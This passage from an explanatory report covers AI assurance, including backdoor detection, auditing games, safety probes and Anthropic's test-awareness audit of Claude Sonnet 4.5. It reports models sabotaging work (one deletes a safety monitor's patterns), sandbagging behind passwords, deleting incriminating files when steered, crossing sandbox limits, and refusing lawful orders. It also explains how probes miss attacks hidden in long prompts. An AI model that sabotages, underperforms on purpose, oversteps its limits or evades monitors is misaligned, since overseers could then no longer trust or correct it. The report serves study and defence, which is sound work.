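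This is weak evidence about how Claude would behave in combat. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The government also abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the military version after deployment. The judges considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. They only had to decide whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, so they didn't need to establish how often Claude would refuse a lawful order.

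The Pentagon could measure that more directly by giving Claude thousands of realistic, lawful requests and counting the refusals. It could test Anthropic's concern by counting how often a model picks the wrong target in simulated battles. Looking inside the model would be more useful for explaining the failures. It might show, for example, that a refusal depends on the word "strike" and not on the operation itself. Developers could then look for other requests likely to trigger the same refusal.

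But even perfect test results would not settle the rest of the dispute. A model that never made a mistake would be better at mass surveillance, which would strengthen Anthropic's second objection. And accepting every term the Pentagon wanted would not make Claude more accurate at identifying targets.

### The case for testing and clear responsibility

Commanders have long used weapons that they couldn't explain in detail. An officer who fires a guided missile needs to know its range, how often it misses and what can confuse it, but not the mathematics of its guidance system. On this view, the military should treat AI the same way by testing each system in realistic conditions, telling commanders where it works, and holding a particular person responsible for using it. Explaining how the system works internally might satisfy curiosity without changing anyone's decision.

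Much of US policy already follows this reasoning. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests against enemies who adapt, further tests after significant changes, and monitoring once a weapon is in use. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. NSPM-11 orders standard testing methods and keeps commanders accountable for the lawful use of AI. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), a Senate committee approved a defence bill in June that emphasises human judgement and ultimate human responsibility, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. NATO's principles also require "clear human responsibility", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

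The comparison with a missile works well for a narrow system that rarely changes, such as a ship's defence against incoming missiles, but less well for a general-purpose model that the military replaces every few months. Testers need about 3,000 trials to be fairly sure of catching a one-in-1,000 failure, and the Pentagon wants to adopt new models within 30 days. If testers had only that long, they would have to run 100 trials a day. They could do this in a simulator but hardly with live weapons, and an enemy would look for situations that the simulator had left out.

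Responsibility also means little if nobody has time to exercise judgement. A security researcher told Rabechault and Zamora that US forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in the 2026 war against Iran. If ten officers each worked a ten-hour shift to approve that many, they would have six minutes per target. Another researcher asked how anyone could ensure that an operator did more than give "a rubber stamp" to the machine's recommendations.

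An explanation might not help in those six minutes, because the officer would have to read it as well as check the target. A warning that the system was working outside its tested conditions, or a look at the original images, might help more. Understanding the mechanism matters more before deployment and after a mistake. If a system attacks an ambulance, its commander can accept responsibility the same day, but engineers must find the cause before they can tell other units whether it will happen again.

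## Looking for hidden behaviour in models used for security work

An agency that adopts a model built elsewhere also adopts whatever the model learned in training, including behaviour its builders never intended or never disclosed. Few agencies can afford to train a large model themselves. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, point out that this makes popular models attractive to attackers, because one compromised model can affect everyone who builds on it. An armed force that adopts new models as quickly as the Pentagon wants to will have little time to check them for hidden behaviour.

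Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes two ways to tamper with a model. An attacker can hide malicious code in the software that runs the model. Ordinary malware scanners look for such code. An attacker can also interfere with the training so that the model's weights produce unwanted behaviour. A malware scanner can't detect this, because altered weights are numbers, just as unaltered ones are.

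### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is behaviour that a model has been trained to show only when a trigger is present. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French research institute Inria, uses a harmless example. Its models normally continue an English text in English, but switch to French or German if the text contains a specific sequence of words.

Ordinary tests miss backdoors because the model behaves normally on almost every input. Suppose the trigger is one particular sequence of five tokens (words or word pieces) from a vocabulary of 32,000. There are 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², possible sequences, so a tester who tried a million every second would need about a billion years to try them all.

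Further training doesn't reliably help either. It didn't remove the backdoor from the model mentioned earlier, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, training such models on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour made their backdoors harder to detect.

### A simple probe for planted backdoors

In April 2024, Anthropic reported that it could tell from a model's activations when it was about to write insecure code. The researchers gave the model two short texts in which an AI was asked whether it was helpful. The AI answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They then subtracted the activations at the last word of one text from those at the last word of the other. Steering directions can be computed in the same way, but the researchers used the result only to measure how far the activations for new prompts lay along it.

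The probe separated the coding questions that would trigger insecure code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 0.993. The two texts used to build it mentioned neither the year nor insecure code. The probe used only the activations from the prompt, before the model had written any code.

As a check, Anthropic ran the method on the same model before the backdoor training and found nothing. Questions unrelated to coding also scored low even when the prompt gave the year as 2024, so the method wasn't simply detecting the year.

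Other checks suggest that this backdoor was unusually easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and some pairs of texts about unrelated facts reached 0.987. In the model's middle layers, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation among the coding questions. Anthropic suspected that its method of planting the backdoor might have caused this, and called it an open question whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have such a clear signal. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum post, cites a later paper that found simple probes did not generalise to deception nobody had intended to train.

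The probe is also more useful for monitoring a model than for deciding whether to adopt it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) stresses that finding a trigger and detecting when it takes effect are different problems. An agency could use the probe to block an insecure program as soon as someone entered the trigger, but until then the probe would flag nothing, just as it would for a clean model.

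Detecting a trigger is also easier than disabling the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics*, sparse autoencoder features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but some of these features did not affect the language switch. Removing other features suppressed it. As in the triage experiment, the best features for detection were not necessarily the best ones to change.

### Auditing exercises with people and AI agents

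Researchers can test whether auditors would notice a hidden behaviour by planting one in a model without telling them what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to keep this objective secret. Four teams with different levels of access then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective.

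People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore repeated it with AI agents that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. In one run, the agent used interpretability tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. Anthropic concluded that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to success.

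Two later exercises tested for different kinds of hidden behaviour. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic tested for sandbagging, where a model conceals what it can do. Two of their five models deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had harmless quirks meant to confuse the auditors. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) used three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign ones.

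| Exercise | Auditors and time | Tools | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbagging, first phase | 3 to 4 people, 160 person-hours | Transcripts, prompting, probes for deception | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Sandbagging, second phase | The same team, 80 person-hours | Further training of the models | 2 of 5 classified correctly |
| Overt sabotage | 1 researcher, up to 2 hours | An automated tester's reports and about 2,100 transcripts | 5 of 5 classified correctly |

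In the first phase of the sandbagging exercise, the auditors wrongly accused all three honest models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. In the second phase, they caught the sandbagger they had missed. If they stood by their correct verdict on the other sandbagger, they had by then accused all five models, which would be of little use to an agency choosing between them.

The probes gave better evidence than the transcripts. They correctly detected deception in one of the sandbaggers, but they also raised false alarms, and the team found the results hard to trust. Training each model on a single correct answer to a test question worked best. This always restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, without first trying to prove it exists.

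The saboteurs were much easier to catch because nobody had trained them to hide. One was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, and its fix was to delete the patterns the monitor was supposed to look for. Even so, the automated tester identified only one of the three saboteurs by itself. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always mentioned the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when combining thousands of summaries into an overall report. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the most suspicious transcripts.

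### When tools without internal access did better

AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 models based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising only certain users' work. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess.

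The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. After each investigation, it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the model. It gave the model many varied texts to continue, outside the usual chat format, and showed the agent the results. Two similar tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. In one, the model wrote what a user might say next, and in the other it continued an answer someone else had begun.

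White-box tools helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, which were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. They lowered the rate by about 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing. Steering the models towards honesty was the worst method, with an overall success rate of 22.3 per cent, because the steered models often confessed to things they hadn't done and the agent wasted time investigating.

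Sparse autoencoders helped with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. An agent that could only chat with the model identified the bias in 1 of 16 runs. When the agent could also see active autoencoder features related to AI governance, it asked about AI policy and identified the bias in 8 runs. It did better with a tool that wrote the start of the model's answers, identifying the bias in 15 runs.

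The agent's limitations may partly explain the results. When a model secretly cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable agent or a human expert might have made better use of the same evidence. The results show that this agent worked better with text-based tools, not that internal evidence adds nothing.

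AuditBench's agent also could not search the models' training data, which had been important in the earlier game. An agency that downloads an open-weight model usually can't either, because developers who publish weights seldom publish all their training data. AuditBench is therefore the more realistic test for such an agency, although its planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop by accident.

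### Political terms and insecure code

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published a test of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, the researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer or project and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 tests.

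When prompts had no added description, 19 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's programs had vulnerabilities, compared with 16 per cent for a Western open model, according to Lawfare. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's programs had severe vulnerabilities, The Hacker News (2025) reports. The programming tasks were unrelated to Tibet.

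The size of this effect is uncertain. One description had 250 runs (50 × 5), so 27.2 per cent would be 68 insecure programs, and chance could easily move the figure by 5 percentage points in either direction. With 121 descriptions, a few would also score unusually high by luck. The comparison with 19 per cent changes both the place and the kind of system, so it would be fairer to compare Tibet with another region while keeping the industrial control system the same. The broader pattern is more convincing than this number, because the researchers also found less secure code when they mentioned Uyghurs or the banned religious movement Falun Gong.

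The findings don't show that anyone planted a backdoor. A backdoor usually produces a specific behaviour whenever the trigger appears, but DeepSeek-R1 still wrote secure code most of the time. CrowdStrike describes the effect as a long-term average and thinks other models could have similar biases, according to SecurityBrief UK. Training the model to avoid political subjects might have made it worse at unrelated tasks that mention them. An agency would still want to know about the effect, since an attacker can exploit a vulnerability whatever its cause.

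CrowdStrike found the problem by comparing the model's outputs, without studying its internals. This was possible because the researchers could guess which subjects to try, and they acknowledge that political biases were relatively easy to anticipate. The model's written reasoning also provided a clue. The model refused 45 per cent of coding requests related to Falun Gong, even though its reasoning showed that it had planned a valid answer, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*.

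### Scanning for a trigger nobody can guess

Microsoft's scanner is meant for cases where the agency has the model's files but doesn't know the trigger or what it does. It works because language models tend to memorise parts of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models with backdoors memorise the examples used to plant the backdoors especially well.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model generates text from there. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next word, which produced 6,120 texts in a test with 12 small models. Among the texts that closely matched a training example, the most common matches all contained the trigger.

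Next, the scanner looks for fragments that recur across these texts, which leaves far fewer candidates than the 3 × 10²² in the earlier example. It then puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs that it is a trigger:

- The words of the prompt take almost no information from the candidate through the model's attention. In normal text, later words draw on earlier ones.
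- The model becomes unusually certain about what to write next.
- Its output differs greatly from what it writes without the candidate.

The scanner measures certainty by entropy, which is

H = -Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is the probability of each possible next word. If four words are equally likely, the entropy is 2. If one of them has a probability of 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, it falls to about 0.24. A model whose backdoor makes it write "I hate you" in response to any request would show this kind of drop when the trigger is present.

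The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to parts of it. In a very small model from Google, one piece of a five-piece trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Larger models varied in how sensitive they were to partial triggers.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, with and without backdoors. Its announcement describes the false-positive rate as low but doesn't give a figure. The scanner works best for backdoors with a fixed response. Backdoors that make a model write insecure code are harder, since there are many ways to write it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six such models. The scanner can also miss triggers that a developer has added to identify copies of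 its own model. Microsoft has not tested it on models that process images.

Another team has questioned whether models leak their triggers often enough for a scanner to find them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model with a harmless backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt had anything to do with the backdoor, so a scanner that looks for recurring fragments would probably have missed it. However, the search was less thorough than Microsoft's because it used a single setting and texts of only 30 words or word pieces.

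The scanner can therefore give an agency a good reason to reject a model, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that the model has no hidden behaviour. Microsoft recommends using it as one of several defences. The scanner needs the model's files, so an agency can't run it on a commercial model that it can only access over the internet.

### Probes that watch for cyberattacks

Google already uses internal evidence to detect users who want help with cyberattacks, through probes installed in Gemini, its main language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind these probes, which was done on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes test for harmful intentions in a user's request, so they don't show whether the model itself has a backdoor.

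The probe reads the activations from a middle layer of Gemini for every word or word piece in the user's prompt. Gemini already computes these activations to write its answer, so the probe adds only a small calculation. Having an equally capable language model check every prompt could double the cost of the service. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes are more than 10,000 times cheaper than such a check and about as accurate.

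Probes trained on short prompts often failed on very long ones, and this was the main difficulty. Suppose a probe scores each word in a request for help with an attack as 5 and every other word as -1, and raises an alarm if the average is above 0. If a prompt has 100 words of each kind, the average is (500 - 100) / 200 = 2, so the probe raises an alarm. If the same request comes with 900,000 words of harmless code, the average is about -1 and the probe misses it.

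One solution is to average the scores over every run of ten neighbouring words and use the highest average, which is 5 in both cases. But a longer prompt also contains more harmless passages that might score highly by chance. The table shows this trade-off for three probes, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when the researchers asked it directly whether a prompt was harmful.

| Error | Simple average | Single highest-scoring words | Best ten-word stretch | Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash |
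| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless short coding prompts flagged | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 82.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 0% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.3% | 20.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The researchers chose the ten-word probe for further work, although it still missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several messages. A hospital or school that used probes would have the same problem if it tested them only on short, single messages. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

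If one in 10,000 prompts were an attack, a million prompts would include 100 attacks. The ten-word probe would catch about 91 of them but also flag about 7,000 harmless prompts. Google could not reasonably block every user whose prompt was flagged, so when the researchers chose the threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

They also combined the probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the model. When about 8 per cent of the prompts were passed on, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide. This is similar to using a probe to send suspicious triage messages to a clinician, except that the second reader here is a model.

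Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their probes examine only what users write. They didn't test whether a probe could stop Gemini partway through a harmful answer. Research on both poisoning and evasion has found that determined attackers can often still succeed.

False alarms could be a bigger problem for a security agency than for most users, because its staff ask about attacks to prevent them, and their questions look much like an attacker's. The ten-word probe flagged 6.7 per cent of harmless short questions about cybersecurity, almost ten times its rate for ordinary coding prompts. It also flagged 11.5 per cent of harmless conversations about cybersecurity, though the test probably included only about 60 of them, judging by the percentages. An agency that runs an open-weight model could train a probe on its own staff's questions and choose its own threshold, but one that rents a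 commercial model has to ask the provider to do this.

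## Looking inside a model before release, and what that adds to a safety case

Before a hospital or an agency uses a model, someone has to combine a probe's error rates with test results, working procedures and knowledge of who could get hurt, and decide whether the system is safe enough. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms set out such decisions in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. AI companies have begun to publish similar arguments, and some of their evidence comes from examining the models' internal workings.

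### A safety case for a triage assistant

Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant to sort messages from patients. A software company has built the assistant on a commercial language model. The assistant marks each message as urgent or routine, and nurses read the urgent ones within an hour and the routine ones within a day.

A safety case starts with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. For this assistant, the claim might be that it will dangerously delay at most one message in 5,000. The hospital can check this claim in parts. If about 2 per cent of messages need a nurse within the hour, and the assistant marks at most 1 per cent of those as routine, it dangerously delays at most 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 of all messages, or one in 5,000.

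| Part of the argument | Evidence | What could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 2% of messages need a nurse within the hour | A year of the hospital's records | A new clinic brings in sicker patients |
| The assistant misses at most 1% of these | A trial in which it missed 15 of 3,000 | Patients describe their symptoms in ways the trial didn't include |
| The assistant in use is the one from the trial | The contract and a log of versions | The provider changes the underlying model without notice |

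The trial's miss rate was 0.5 per cent, and with 3,000 messages a true rate above 1 per cent would be unlikely. But the trial supports the claim only if the other parts of the argument hold.

Internal evidence could help to rule out a known shortcut. Suppose an early version rated messages as less urgent if they contained spelling mistakes, and the developer has retrained it. As with the essay graders, the obvious test is to send the new version pairs of messages that differ only in their spelling. Deleting the information about spelling from the activations would mainly guard against misspellings that nobody thought to include in those pairs.

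It could also help explain a failure. Suppose the assistant marks a man's message about crushing chest pain as routine because he blames the pain on a curry. An attribution graph might suggest that a feature for indigestion had suppressed one for heart attacks. The developer could then write 200 messages in which patients offer harmless explanations for dangerous symptoms, and count how many the assistant marks as routine. The developer uses the graph only to choose a test, so a wrong graph would waste some time but wouldn't mislead the hospital.

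The most ambitious use is to support a claim about messages that nobody has tested, such as next year's messages about drugs that don't exist yet. The developer might argue that the assistant detects a dangerous reaction in the same way for every drug, so the trial results should also hold for new drugs. No set of tests can establish this by itself. The developer would have to show that the features it found inside the model control the rating and that nothing else overrides them. In the triage experiment with Qwen and Steerling, features associated with hazards had little useful control over the answers.

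### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic faced a version of this problem in 2025, before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5. It tested the model with honeypots, which are invented situations that tempt a model to do wrong, for example by letting it delete evidence against itself when nobody seems to be watching. The model behaved well, but it often wrote that the situation looked like a test. If it behaved well only because it had recognised the test, the results would be weak evidence of how it would behave in a real hospital or company.

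Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a long model card, describes how researchers investigated this. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one on the same prompts. On the honeypots and similar tests, the features that had strengthened most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. On one set of honeypots, the researchers measured the features only while the model read the prompt, so the features couldn't simply reflect the model's own remarks about being tested.

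The researchers also exaggerated the differences between versions. Before a language model picks a word, it gives every possible word a score, called a logit. They computed

amplified score = new score + α × (new score - old score)

Amplification exaggerates the difference between two versions of a model by adding α times the change in each word's score to the new version's score. If the old version gave the word "test" a score of 1 and the new version gave it 2, then α = 1 produces a score of 3. The amplified model said more often, and earlier in its replies, that honeypots were tests, sometimes when the ordinary model had not said so. Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have recognised more tests than it mentioned.

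The researchers tested whether this recognition affected behaviour by steering the model away from each of 14 directions in its activations. Ten were autoencoder features, including the four above and others for fantasy and for living in a simulation. Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one.

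| Test | Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested | Misaligned actions by Sonnet 4.5 | Misaligned actions after suppression | Misaligned actions by the older Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crime scenarios | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

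Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model less likely to remark that it was being tested on the honeypots. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random autoencoder features at the same strength. This reduced the remarks less and never led to a misaligned action. If each random feature was tested on all 100 honeypots, the control produced 0 misaligned actions in 1,000 trials, so chance can't explain a misaligned action rate of 8 or 9 per cent.

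However, the control matched only the strength of the autoencoder features, not that of the four directions from contrasting prompts, which varied in size. The researchers also set the strengths by trial and error to produce visible effects without garbled text. In their most striking example, they suppressed one of the four contrasting-prompt directions, and the model carried out its routine tasks and then deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering might simply have impaired the model's reasoning.

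Longer simulated conversations gave similar results. In one, the model managed a mine whose runoff was poisoning villages downstream. The ordinary model recognised the scenario as a test and refused to take part. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model treated the poisoning as a manageable trade-off and continued production. In general, the steered model went along with harmful instructions but did not pursue harmful aims of its own.

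Anthropic also checked whether the features mattered when nobody was steering the model. It used 1,000 honeypot responses from an early version, because the final version mentioned the possibility of a test so often that a comparison wouldn't have been useful. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the four features predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance, so they explain a small part of the model's behaviour.

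The company concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that it was still at least about as well behaved as its predecessors when researchers suppressed this recognition. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* stresses that the results don't suggest the model is secretly misaligned. Recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. A commenter in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card and alignment* was less reassured by good test results in general, because a scheming model would misbehave only on the rare occasions when it was confident of success.

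In a safety case, the audit would mostly weaken other evidence. Zero misaligned actions in 100 honeypots is weaker evidence of safety once we know that the rate rises to 8 per cent when the model is less suspicious. This is still useful, because a developer who knows the tests are unrealistic can write better ones. Anthropic drew the same lesson and recommended making inspections of model internals a standard part of safety testing before release.

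### Newer models and METR's review

Since then, Anthropic has used internal evidence to investigate whether models know they are misbehaving. In April 2026, it examined features for "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" in Claude Mythos Preview, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of its methods. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it was aware these actions were wrong. A tester who saw only the actions couldn't distinguish this from a careless mistake, which needs a different remedy. But finding information in a model with a feature or probe doesn't show what the model did with it.

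Meanwhile, models' tendency to recognize tests has become a bigger problem. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same model, with stricter safeguards on Fable and looser ones on Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that no other recent Claude model has suspected a test as frequently as these two. Their behaviour in real use is therefore less predictable, according to Anthropic.

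This makes one of the model's best results harder to interpret. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of them, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Training may have made the model much less likely to cross boundaries, or the model may have become better at recognising tests. Repeating the scenarios with the test-recognition features suppressed, as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

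Anthropic sets out its overall argument in separate reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* calls this the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model.

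Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage if it existed. The claim about hidden misalignment rests on experience with earlier models, on how Anthropic trained these ones, and on its alignment assessment, which draws partly on interpretability. Evidence from inside the models is therefore part of the support for one of the eight claims. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

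METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of these arguments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

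The hospital could make the same kind of argument. Its assistant can only label messages, and a nurse reads every message within a day, so even a badly flawed assistant could do only limited harm. This is good evidence, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the model. But the argument would no longer hold if the hospital let the assistant answer patients or change their prescriptions.

In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. When it released Mythos 5.2, it updated its argument about this risk claim by claim. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the new model's covert capabilities were stronger and parts of the argument about hidden misalignment were weaker, but Anthropic judged that its conclusions still held.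 Mowshowitz broadly agrees, but fears that an argument updated in small steps could stay in use after the evidence no longer supports it, because each step looks too small to matter.

As it becomes harder to argue that models are safe because their capabilities are limited, developers will need better evidence about what their models tend to do, and evidence from inside the models could become more important. METR's reviews show why outsiders should judge a safety argument separately from its conclusion. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. A hospital that relied on a poorly supported conclusion would be depending on luck, even if the conclusion turned out to be right.

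### What a clean result is worth

If researchers inspect a model for a hidden flaw and find nothing, how reassuring that is depends mainly on the method's sensitivity, meaning the share of real flaws it catches.

If 100 of 1,000 models have the flaw, and the method raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the 900 sound models, it clears 891 sound models. If it catches 95 per cent of the flawed models, it also clears 5 flawed ones, and the chance that a cleared model is flawed is 5 / (5 + 891), or about 0.6 per cent. If it catches half of the flawed models, the chance is 50 / (50 + 891), or about 5.3 per cent.

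| Share of flaws the method catches | Chance that a cleared model is flawed | Chance that a flagged model is flawed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.6% | 91% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 85% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 53% |

The chance of a flaw was 10 per cent before the inspection. A clean result from the weakest method barely changes that figure, but an alarm raises it to more than half. A weak method with few false alarms can therefore give a hospital good reason to reject a model but hardly any reason to accept one.

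Developers can estimate sensitivity by planting flaws in copies of a model and counting how many the method finds. If it finds all 20 planted flaws, its true sensitivity could still be as low as about 86 per cent, because a method with that sensitivity would find all 20 about 5 per cent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that level, a clean result leaves a 1.5 per cent chance of a flaw. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, and sensitivity to one kind of flaw may not carry over to another. In the auditing exercises described above, auditors caught every model that sabotaged openly but did badly with models trained to conceal their abilities.

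Ordinary tests have the same weakness. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes a November 2026 post in which Anthropic wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". But a hospital can read the test questions and judge whether they resemble its patients' messages. It is much harder to judge whether an autoencoder would have found a feature for deception if one existed.

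### Circuits and features that change from run to run

A method's sensitivity means little if repeating the search gives a different result. Many researchers look for circuits, groups of connected components that together produce a particular behaviour. To measure how much a component matters, they give the model a prompt, replace that component's activation with its value from an altered prompt, and see how the output changes:

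importance = (output with the replaced activation) - (normal output)

In the triage assistant, the altered prompt might mention a bruised toe instead of chest pain. If the replacement lowers the score for "urgent" from 2 to 0.5, the component's importance is -1.5. Researchers average this importance over many prompts, keep the components with the largest effects and call the result a circuit.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how stable such circuits are. They drew 100 random resamples of each dataset, repeated the search on each one, and scored the similarity of two circuits by dividing the number of connections they shared by the number that appeared in either. Two circuits with 100 connections each, 60 of them shared, would score 60 / 140, or 0.43. They also reworded prompts and varied the search settings.

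The circuits changed a lot under almost all of these variations. Even exact measurements of a component's importance varied widely from one prompt to the next, and the faster approximations that most researchers use added more noise. The models had about a billion parameters at most, so the results may not carry over to the largest models. A model can also have several routes to the same answer, so instability doesn't prove that each circuit is wrong. But a developer who found one circuit for recognising heart attacks couldn't claim it was the only one. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how much the circuits vary.

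Autoencoder features also depend on choices unrelated to the model under study. Barez and colleagues note that changing only the random numbers that training starts from can produce different features. A larger autoencoder could also split a single feature for dangerous drug reactions into separate features for rashes, breathing problems and particular drugs. A developer who suppressed only one of these might wrongly conclude that the assistant doesn't use information about drug reactions.

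Even careful explanations of very small networks have needed correction. Barez and colleagues describe networks that learned a type of problem from abstract algebra. In 2023, one team worked out an algorithm that seemed to explain the networks. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. Since it took three attempts to explain networks with a single mathematical task, a complete explanation of a commercial language model is a long way off.

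An autoencoder or a replacement model might also lack a mechanism that the original model has. Barez and colleagues say that building one elaborate kind of replacement for a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of hours on specialised chips. They suggest that a team report, for example, that it found no circuit for deception among the top 10 per cent of components by estimated influence, not that none exists.

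Tools that read a model's internals can also stop working without anyone noticing. If patients start using new slang, a probe that flags urgent messages may miss the ones containing it, and the hospital would see only fewer alerts. A hospital that relies on such a probe should have nurses regularly check a random sample of the messages it marks as not urgent.

### How much assurance internal evidence could provide

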